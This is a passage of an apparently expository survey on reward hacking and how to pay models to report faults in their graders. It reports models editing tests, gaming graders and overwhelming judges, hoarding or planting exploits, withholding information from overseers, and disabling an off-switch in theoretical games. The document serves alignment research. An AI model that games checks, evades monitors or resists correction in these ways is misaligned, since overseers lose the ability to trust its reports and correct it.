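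An agent can also treat feedback as evidence but misread it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that uses its reward to infer an unknown utility function, then judges the outcome by what it has inferred. The agent assumes each reward is accurate, even after altering its own sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. When it observes a reward of *r*, it keeps only the utility functions that would have given *r* for that outcome, so it always concludes that the outcome is worth *r*.

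In their example, a chess-playing agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The correct one, to which it gives a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a lost game, and the other assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to +1. Only the incorrect function fits a reward of +1 for a lost game, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the loss at +1.

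Everitt and Hutter's remedy, value reinforcement learning with a consistency constraint, compares two probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show *r* in state *s*, and C(r | s) is the probability that the state is really worth *r*. If the agent loses and alters the sensor, B gives +1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. The constraint allows the agent to take an action only if B and C agree in every state that could result. The value of an action then simplifies to

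V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

summed over states *s* and utility functions *u*. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

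They also tried the idea in a toy model with 20 states. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with a working sensor.

The observed reward does not appear in the simplified formula, so the agent has no reason to corrupt its sensor, but it also has no reason to repair it. The model contains only one action and one reward, so better information could not improve a later decision. Everitt and Hutter expect an agent with the constraint to prefer a more informative signal, but they leave the extension to several steps for future work. The designer also has to ensure that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter offer only preliminary ways to do this.

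### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) gave a more general definition of when an agent can manipulate what it learns about its reward. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's reward function. Being a banker then gives a reward of 10, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1.

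A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines the reward function, or the probability of each candidate, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a history *h* of actions and observations has to be

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

summed over the possible environments μ. A process is unriggable if the reward function it is expected to produce, averaged over the possible results, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is riggable.

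The same question to the same parents can fall under any of these definitions, depending on what the child believes:

- If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child only finds out what both of them think.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of each career is one half whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
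- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks a career by picking a parent.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. That counterpart may use odd mixtures of the original reward functions, so being unriggable doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the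 process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Riggable processes can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the mother gives 1 less than asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of the reward functions.

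A riggable process can also give the agent a reason to avoid feedback. In a gridworld version, the agent can walk to a parent to ask which career to pursue, and it collects money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor. Until it asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. It valued this at 4.9, but the true value was −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

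Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour. It can put its own reward function there. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what people would have written.

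In the gridworld, the correct reward function was defined as the one the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. When the parents' answers were independent and unknown, the agent using this counterfactual walked to the mother, although the father was closer, for an expected reward of 5.0. The standard agent asked the father and expected 5.2, but the true value was 2.45 because he was sometimes wrong. The counterfactual therefore gave the agent a reason to spend extra effort on reliable feedback. When the agent already knew what the mother would say, it didn't ask.

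This protection conflicts with people's ability to correct the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. People must therefore carefully specify an uninfluenceable process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Decoupled feedback aims for similar independence by collecting judgements in a way that prevents an action from influencing the judgement of it.

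### Rewards that adapt to the user

A 2025 proposal shows why the distinction between evidence and definition matters. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest training future agents mainly on measurable signals from the world. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward suited to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network and correct misalignment. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower-level one.

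If the user's satisfaction is the top-level goal, it defines the reward. The process is then riggable, because an agent that can pressure or deceive the user can change the reward function it ends up with. Byrnes (2025) makes this criticism in different terms in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that an agent rewarded for human feedback can gain by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by changing the people. Silver said in an interview that a system that understood people's distress would adapt before it did much harm, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could instead suppress the signs of distress.

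Byrnes's other main criticism would apply even if nobody manipulated the feedback. If the network can give any weights to 100 measured quantities, he argues, a powerful agent would do something dangerous under every combination of weights. It might attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever. Feedback that selects the best combination would not help, because none of the combinations is the intended reward.

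Treating satisfaction as evidence of what the user wants would answer the first criticism but not the second. The agent would also need a model of how satisfaction arises, so that it could disregard satisfaction it had produced by threats. The proposal doesn't describe such a model, and Byrnes expects any learning algorithm inside the reward function to create new ways to game it. His argument is about future agents that learn mostly from experience and plan well enough to resist being switched off. He doesn't extend it to today's language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from human text.

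### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The table shows how the values in the invented example change as the agent becomes more confident that the action is good. The last column shows what the agent would gain if the overseer stopped making errors.

| Confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking an overseer who errs 10% of the time | Asking a perfect overseer | Gain from removing the errors |
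|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 6.8 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.89 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The agent stops asking the imperfect overseer when its confidence passes about 94.7 per cent. It still has a reason to improve the overseer above that level, but this reason disappears as its confidence approaches certainty.

The agent may also be able to learn from other sources. If it could find out the true value of the action by giving up 0.5, for instance by studying records of what the person has done before, it would expect 7.5 instead of 6.8. It would then have no use for the overseer, who would still stop one good action in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and then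 decide whether to act.

One reply is that an agent that has learned the intended reward no longer needs correcting. Even then, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, which would be a reason to keep the switch. The more serious problem is that the agent may be confident and wrong. Suppose its designers gave the possibility of −20 a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The agent values acting at 10 and asking at 9, so it acts, although the true expected value of acting is 4. It would also interpret every veto as an error by the overseer. The same problem arises with Byrnes's 100 measured quantities if no combination of them matches what the user wants.

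*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty matters in a version where the person sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain. The agent also needs a realistic view of the overseer. If the overseer errs 10 per cent of the time but the agent believes the rate is 40 per cent, it will value asking at 3.2 and act alone.

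Designers could make the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a variant of their game in which the robot receives a noisy observation of the person's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

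### Helping people by showing them less

An agent with a reason to improve people's decisions may have no reason to keep them informed. In the invented example, suppose the overseer errs 15 per cent of the time after reading a full report and 10 per cent after reading a short summary. Sending only the summary is worth 0.6 more to the agent, so it withholds the full report.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in games where neither the person nor the AI assistant sees everything. An action interferes with observation if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the person more information. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goals might still interfere.

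An assistant may hide information because the person makes more mistakes when given all of it, as with the full report. It may also hide information to learn the person's preferences. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a red chair and a blue one, and the blue one has a crack. A shopper who sees the crack will choose red whatever colour they like. If the assistant hides the crack, the choice reveals the shopper's favourite colour, which may help with many later purchases. Emmons and colleagues proved that this second incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want, or if the person plays optimally instead of choosing whatever gives the best immediate result.

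The remaining reason to interfere is that the assistant knows something it has no other way to communicate. For example, it might blank out a display as an agreed warning signal, which can be the best move even if the person also plays optimally. The blank display contains less information than a reading, but a person who knows the code learns from the assistant's choice to blank it. Emmons and colleagues show that this is compatible with keeping people informed overall, by proving that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. In their experimental model, interference let the assistant communicate what it knew but destroyed other useful information, and its incentive to interfere grew with how much private information it had.

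Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though with more uncertainty. Real users seldom know a trained system's policy. If they find that the system has hidden a reading, they can't tell from that alone whether it was helping them decide or avoiding a correction.

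## Paying the learner to report faults in its tasks and graders

An agent that is uncertain about its reward may have its own reasons to improve people's feedback. Developers can also reward such improvements directly. During training, they let the model file a fault report, with evidence that its task or grader is broken or exploitable. A valid report earns more reward than exploiting the fault would have, and the developers then fix the fault. This can work even if the model doesn't plan for reward or doubt what its reward should be, as long as it files some valid reports during training.

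### From labelled exploits to paid reports

The idea took shape in informal online discussions among alignment researchers, and it isn't settled who had it first. The earliest of the better-known versions seems to have been a way to find exploits before the real training run. In a preliminary run, the developers tell a model that it is testing the task for weaknesses. Each time it finds an exploit, it should write "CHEAT", explain the exploit and then use it. The developers then search the answers for the label, fix the real exploits and train again with an ordinary prompt. They could also give the model extra reward for real exploits and penalize it slightly for spurious ones.

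A later proposal moved the reports into ordinary training, where an accepted report would earn 110 per cent of the score for passing the task. The argument was that an honest assistant who noticed a test was easy to cheat on would tell the people who set it. Rewarding reports should therefore strengthen the model's honesty, which rewarding hacks can damage.

Another version came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The model finishes its work and sees its grade before the grade is used in training. If the grade is higher than the work deserves, the model can withdraw the work and submit a fault report instead. It receives more reward for a good report than it would have from the inflated grade, and a penalty for a bad report. Once the fault is repaired, the model returns to the same task with a note crediting it for the discovery.

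An essay from August 2026 proposed a broader right of appeal. The model could pause at any point to object that the task is impossible or ambiguous, and could also challenge the grader's verdict. If a task turned out to be impossible, the developers would restart the episode. If nobody could tell who was right, the developers could mark the episode as unresolved and not train on it.

### Proving that a grader is faulty

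Under the 110 per cent proposal, the model describes the exploit and submits two short answers that differ by only a few lines. Both should obviously fail the task, but the grader passes one of them. Suppose a grader treats printed text as evidence that a program works, a fault that *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives as an example. The model could submit two broken programs, one of which also prints "All tests passed". If only that program passes, a judge can tell, without solving the task, that the printed line is responsible.

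Several language models with different prompts would judge each report, and a human security expert would confirm the ones they accept. If a report's demonstration failed, the developers could give the report to a model trained to hack and see whether it could make the exploit work.

Commenters on the later proposal suggested a more mechanical test. The developers give the reporter's instructions to a weaker model and check whether its reward rises sharply on a random sample of tasks. The weaker model must also classify the instructions as an exploit, since good advice about the task would raise its reward too. The reporter could include a patch, and the developers could then check whether it stops the exploit. Some faults hardly need a judge, such as access to a file that should be off limits, which a model can prove by pointing to the file.

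The 110 per cent proposal also mixes two kinds of control task into training. The developers are confident that some of these tasks are secure, so a report against one of them suggests that the model is reporting too freely. Others contain a known fault. Reporting that fault earns the usual bonus, while exploiting it brings a severe penalty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows that developers can plant an exploit in a task and have a program detect when the model uses it, for instance in a game of Wordle where the model can find the hidden solution.

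Once the judges accept a report, the developers repair or withdraw the task and check other tasks for the same fault. They may also search earlier answers to see how many exploited it. If too many did, they could go back to a version of the model saved before the problem started.

### What the payment has to outweigh

An invented example shows how accurate the judges have to be. The model receives a reward of 1 for passing the task, 1.1 for an accepted report and nothing for a rejected one. It has a 20 per cent chance of solving the task honestly, so an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2. If judges accept a false report with probability *q*, filing one has an expected reward of 1.1*q*. A false report has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when *q* exceeds 0.2/1.1, or about 18 per cent.

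If a rejected report costs 0.5, a false report pays only when

1.1q − 0.5(1 − q) > 0.2,

which requires *q* to exceed 0.7/1.6, or about 44 per cent. But the same charge discourages true reports, because judges sometimes reject those too. A model that has found a reliable exploit can earn 1 by using it, so reporting has to be worth more than 1. The table shows how the requirements change with the payment and the charge.

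| Reward for an accepted report | Cost of a rejected report | Judges must accept more than this share of true reports | Judges must accept less than this share of false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 91% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 94% | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 28% |

A larger reward makes true reports worth filing even if judges accept fewer of them, but it also strengthens the incentive to file false ones. That incentive is strongest on tasks the model can't do. If the model's chance of solving a task falls to 2 per cent and rejected reports carry no penalty, a false report has a higher expected reward than attempting the task once judges accept more than about 1.8 per cent of false reports.

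Under the 110 per cent proposal, the model receives no reward or penalty for an occasional rejected report, and has to try the task again without the option to report. In the example, filing a false report first then has an expected reward of 1.1*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.2 for any *q* above zero. Deterrence therefore has to come entirely from the proposal's penalties for frequent false reports and for reports against secure tasks.

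### Making stated confidence honest

The August 2026 essay would have the model state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and reward it for the accuracy of that number. This uses a proper scoring rule, a payment for stated probabilities that is highest on average when the probabilities are honest. A common one is the Brier score, which charges (x − y)², where *x* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability is *q*, the expected charge is

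q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)².

The number the model states doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *q*. If an appeal has a 30 per cent chance of success, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 30 per cent and 0.57 if it states 90 per cent.

A Brier penalty alone gives the model no reason to appeal, because an appeal with even odds brings an average penalty of 0.25 and staying silent brings none. The essay suggests two remedies. The developers can sometimes force the model to begin an appeal and state its probability, then penalise it if that probability is high and it had not appealed on its own. They can also include tasks they know are impossible and penalise the model for failing to object. The forced appeals have to continue even then, because the model might learn to recognise the impossible tasks and appeal only on those.

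Another option is to subtract the Brier charge from the payment for an accepted report. In the invented example, filing is then worth 1.1q − q(1 − q), and the learner gains from a false report only if judges accept more than 40 per cent of such reports. However, the judges must not see the stated probability. Suppose that claiming 90 per cent instead of 30 raises the chance of acceptance from 30 to 60 per cent. The learner then gains by exaggerating, because the honest report is worth 0.33 − 0.21 = 0.12 and the exaggerated one 0.66 − 0.33 = 0.33.

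Even a perfectly calibrated model gives accurate probabilities only for what the judges will decide, not for whether its reports are true. If the judges reliably accept a certain kind of false report, the model can submit one, correctly state a high probability that it will be accepted, and receive the full reward.

### Confessing after the task

In OpenAI's confession training, from late 2025, the model finishes its answer and then has to say whether it hacked the task or did anything else suspicious. The reward for this confession doesn't depend on the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated can still gain by admitting it. The model writes the confession with access to its whole record of the task, including any reasoning that an outside monitor might miss.

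Developers have to keep the reward for the task separate from the reward for confessing. Suppose exploiting a fault earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.2 and a valid confession earns 0.5. If the total reinforced the whole episode, cheating and confessing would earn 1.5, and the model would learn to cheat in order to have something to confess. Developers therefore let the confession's reward affect only the text of the confession. This separation is imperfect because the same network produces both the attempt and the confession, so training on one may affect the other.

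Confession training alone does not make the exploit less rewarding. One suggestion is to treat the confession as a fault report, using it to repair the task and leaving the hacked answer out of training. The model would then have nothing to gain from its answer once it had noticed a fault. Penalising the answer would be worse, because it would give the model a reason to hide the exploit from its own later confession.

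*hacktrace* (2026) illustrates another problem with penalties that depend on self-reports. It compared two penalties for cheating in a coding task, one based on the model's self-report and the other on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. Late in training, both kept cheating at about 1 per cent. But the self-report penalty increasingly fell on honest solutions too, eventually reducing their reward by an average of 0.75 units each, while the detector penalty reduced it by almost nothing. The model also passed fewer held-out tests honestly under the self-report penalty (16.8 per cent against 21.5 per cent), though with seven pairs of runs this difference was not statistically significant.

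### Giving models a way to stop

Even without a reward, current models often report a broken task if they have a clear way to do so. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. They either changed the expected result of one test or added a second test that contradicted the first. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate showed how often it cheated.

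They built 349 such tasks, in both versions, from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the tasks and o3 on 49 per cent, even though the prompt told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything or code that counted how often a test had called it. The models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and received feedback each time they failed.

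Zhong and colleagues then let the models end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention. Cheating fell to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and 12 per cent for o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. The models were neither trained nor rewarded for flagging, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model learns that flagging is rewarded. The results do suggest that some models would flag often enough at the start of training for a reward to reinforce the behaviour.

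The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On a set of simpler programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one. o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strictest prompt.

The Hugging Face incident may be an extreme case of a model with no way to object. According to an outside analysis of OpenAI's account, the agents' files were missing from their working environment, the grader did not detect that the task was impossible, and the agents apparently had no way to report the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answer keys. A missing file is easy to prove, because a program outside the environment can check for it.

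Accounts differ on whether this happened during training or evaluation. METR's report calls it an evaluation, while Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI's timeline mentions a training run and a reward signal. If the agents were in training, training could have reinforced a successful hack, and developers could have rewarded an appeal instead. The incident doesn't show whether agents capable of such an attack would have used an appeal. They might have objected to the missing files and still tried to find out how the scorer worked.

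### Training models to report bugs

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes close to directly testing rewards for reporting faults, although the faults were in the material the model reviewed and not in its own grader. In one version, a language model examined a short Python function and called it correct or buggy. If the model answered "buggy", it had to include an input on which the function failed. A checker ran the function and a correct version on that input, and the model earned a reward of *r* if the function failed. If the model answered "correct", it earned *b* without any check. It could therefore always earn *b* by calling a buggy function correct, which Bottman and Oblomkov call bluffing.

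If the checker accepts a share *p* of the model's counterexamples, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* on average. Honesty should survive training if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models started with *p* at 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on two code models, on logic puzzles and on mathematical problems where the model could earn a guaranteed reward by saying "I don't know". Honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run above the threshold, although in some runs on code it first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped.

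Checking the evidence helped partly by making models better at proving faults. Below the threshold, some models recovered because they got better at this before they stopped trying. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that paid for the honest verdict at random and had the same average payment at the start. They ran nine matched pairs below the threshold. Five of the runs with the checker stayed honest or recovered, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

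Setting the reward for reports too high caused a different problem. With *r* at about 2.7 times *b*, the code model with the success rate of 0.735 recognised correct programs about as often after training as before (79 per cent against 80). With *r* at about 4.1 times *b*, it recognised only 45 per cent of them and called most of the rest buggy. The other code model fell from 74 to 52 per cent at the same ratio of *pr* to *b*. No input can make a correct program fail the check, so false reports could not be rewarded in this experiment, and by the earlier payoff calculation neither model should have filed any. They filed them because rewarding the models for saying "buggy" about buggy programs also made them more likely to say it about correct ones.

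Developers who reward fault reports should therefore expect some false ones even if their judges never accept any. The result comes from one run for each code model at each reward level, and both models were small. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for reports and reducing it once the model gets better at finding proof. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67 per cent honest at a reward level where models trained at that level from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent before partly recovering.

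A simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activity before training could still separate the true cases from the false ones after the model had learned to bluff on the easier logic puzzles. A model that has stopped reporting faults may therefore still be able to recognise them.

### Penalties and inoculation

The more common approach is to penalise hacks that a monitor detects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares this with other methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In its coding environment, the model could replace the function that tested its solutions. The project's first write-up gives these rates of hacking after training, averaged over three runs:

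| Treatment during training | Rate of hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Discard hacks, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalise hacks, perfect monitor | About 0% |
| Penalise hacks, monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% |
| Penalise hacks, classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0% |

With a perfect monitor, the model also solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. When a language model acted as the monitor instead, it caught most hacks but wrongly flagged so many other answers that its overall accuracy was only about 50 per cent. Penalties based on its verdicts still suppressed hacking, but the model being trained did not learn to code as well.

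The run behind the 15 per cent average shows how a penalty can fail. A correct answer earned 3.5, while a hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5, the same as most wrong answers. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks, a hack is worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

This is still more than 0.5, so a model that can't solve the problem gains by hacking. If an accepted fault report earned 110 per cent of 3.5, or 3.85, reporting would earn more on average than hacking as long as judges accepted more than about 21 per cent of true reports. Without the monitor, they would have to accept 91 per cent. These acceptance rates are calculated, since the experiments did not include paid reports.

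Inoculation prompting leaves the exploit in place and tries to limit what the model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added instructions to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". They then used the model without those instructions. Their explanation is that a model that already cheats when told to can fit the training examples without becoming more inclined to cheat. In four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skills the developers wanted. Prompts that drew more cheating from the model before training generally gave better protection.

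Wichers and colleagues tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. The method requires developers to know in advance which behaviour to ask for, and it sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests. In the reinforcement learning experiments with Qwen3-4B, it gave modest and inconsistent protection, and in some runs the model learned the hack almost completely. Its main advantage may be that it reduces the wider misalignment that hacking can cause, by 75 to 90 per cent according to one estimate.

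Penalties and inoculation both leave the grader's faults in place. A penalty depends on a monitor that can recognise the hack, and inoculation lets the model keep earning reward from the fault. Fault reports are harder to set up, but each accepted report can lead to a fix for every later model trained on the task.

### Fooling the judges of reports

Training a model to file successful reports also trains it to persuade whoever judges them. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an example from ordinary grading. When its developers used their grader as a reward, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. Once the developers noticed this, they stopped it by adding a check on style.

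Judges can also accept a plausible excuse. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating in finished work. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the simpler tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the software repairs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code that contradicted its instructions and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. The August 2026 essay suggests that one judge should first decide without seeing the model's argument, and a second judge should then compare that decision with one made after reading the argument.

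Better records of training would not replace these judges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a monitor can't tell successful hacks from correct answers even if it can see every prompt, answer and grade, along with the details of the model's training, because those records don't show whether the grader was right. A fault report helps only if it leads someone to compare the answer with the intended task.

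Even the paired demonstration proves only that the grader accepts an answer the judge believes to be wrong. A model could write a correct program that looks wrong, pair it with a broken one and report a fault that doesn't exist. But a model that can do this could also have solved the task and earned 1, so a reward of 1.1 for the report would gain it only 0.1 more. This is a reason to keep the reward for reports just above the reward for the task.

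### Planting and hoarding faults

A model that is rewarded for reporting faults and can alter its tasks has a motive to plant faults and report them later, as in the cycle of breaking and repairing a reward system. This would be difficult in most training tasks, because each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the task and the faults come from the developers. Letting the model write patches makes it easier, since a patch could contain a new fault. One suggestion is to have the model write only brief advice and a trusted model write the patch.

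Hoarding means exploiting a fault repeatedly instead of reporting it. Suppose the model will meet the same fault in ten tasks and can earn 10 by exploiting it every time. If it reports the fault in the first task and the developers fix it, the model earns 1.1 for the report and 0.2 for each of nine honest attempts, a total of 2.9. The reward for the report would have to exceed 8.2 to make reporting better than hoarding. If the developers instead left the fault in place and rewarded every report, the model would earn 11 by reporting. The model therefore has a motive to hoard because the developers fix what it reports, which is the purpose of the reports.

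This matters only for a model that considers its reward across tasks. Ordinary training scores each attempt separately, so a report that earns 1.1 beats an exploit that earns 1, whatever happens to the task afterwards. Developers could reduce the problem further by rewarding every copy of the model that reports the same fault before the fault is fixed. A model might also report a minor fault and keep quiet about a serious one, which is why the August 2026 essay calls for confessions to list every hack in an episode.

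### Teaching the model to look for exploits

Searching for faults may make a model better at hacking. EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models found about 35 per cent of those in 13 categories they had not trained on. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5 per cent. The examples taught the models to use exploits rather than report them, so paying for reports could have a smaller effect.

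A model that finds an exploit may also keep using it. In the Wordle experiment, models played ten games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Three of the five models tried the hack, often only after several games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that a model that used it once almost always used it again. If a report is rejected by mistake, or the repair takes time, the model still knows about the exploit.

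The 110 per cent proposal relies on the prompt to limit the learner's habit of searching for exploits. If the prompt asks for reports only during training, the habit should be weaker elsewhere, for the same reason that inoculation prompting works. It may be safer to do much of the search without the learner. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes testing graders automatically before training, by comparing a possibly faulty grader with a stricter one on many answers. In its local experiments, simple searches reliably found answers that graders with realistic faults wrongly rewarded. Developers could also have a separate model search for exploits, as in the earliest version of the idea, and never release that model.

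### Faults that are hard to prove

Most of these methods assume a grader with a clear specification, such as a set of tests for a program. Reward models trained on human preferences have no such specification. Suppose people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, and the reward model learns this preference. The learner could adapt the paired demonstration by submitting two answers that differ only in one compliment and showing that the flattering one scores higher. But someone would still have to decide whether that was a fault or a reasonable preference for politeness.

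The model may also have nothing to report because it exploits a flaw without reasoning about it. It might learn to flatter people this way, much as people use hand gestures without noticing. A model that already flattered people before reinforcement learning would be even less likely to mention it, because it would not have had to discover the behaviour.

Repairs are also harder. Developers can fix a faulty test by editing it, but they can't stop people from liking flattery, so they have to collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. By then, the learner may have found another way to get high scores from it.

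## Training the grader together with the learner

Developers could train the grader and the learner together, instead of retraining the grader each time the learner finds a new exploit. A model would improve the grader, and it might be the learner, a copy of the learner or a separate opponent. This is a stronger incentive to maintain the grader than a reward for reporting faults, because the model changes the grader directly instead of telling people what is wrong with it. The table shows three arrangements that researchers have tried.

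| Arrangement | Who gains | What earns the gain | Standard for a better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model grades its own answers | The model, as learner and grader | Answers it rates highly and, in some versions, judgements it rates highly | Its own judgement |
| A separate grader looks for exploits | The grader, and an opponent that invents exploits | The grader gains by recognising exploits, the opponent by escaping recognition | Labelled examples of genuine and exploitative answers |
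| An agent edits its own code, including code that evaluates it | Versions with high scores, which get more descendants | A higher score | The score itself |

### Models that grade themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model, Llama 2 70B, both answer prompts and grade the answers. They used the grades to pair preferred answers with rejected ones, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. They wanted to avoid a frozen reward model, which can't improve during training and may be no better than the people whose preferences it learned. After three rounds, the model was better at both following instructions and grading. It outperformed several well-known models on AlpacaEval 2.0, including GPT-4 0613.

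This training mainly rewarded better answers, so the grading improved only as a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives this as the reason such training soon stops producing gains. The paper adds a third role, in which the model judges its own judgements and trains on the result. The win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and from 20.6 to 29.1 per cent on Arena-Hard. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that meta-rewarding agreed with human evaluators and GPT-4 significantly better than self-rewarding did, but that progress slowed in later rounds. Before meta-rewarding began, the model had learned to judge from a set of ranked human responses.

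*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the earlier methods did poorly at mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution separately. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts learned to answer "0", which was wrong but produced perfect agreement. The paper instead rewards agreement between answers to differently worded versions of a question. In the published example, a model trained this way reached the correct answer with coherent reasoning. In principle, though, a model could still earn this reward by answering "0" to every version.

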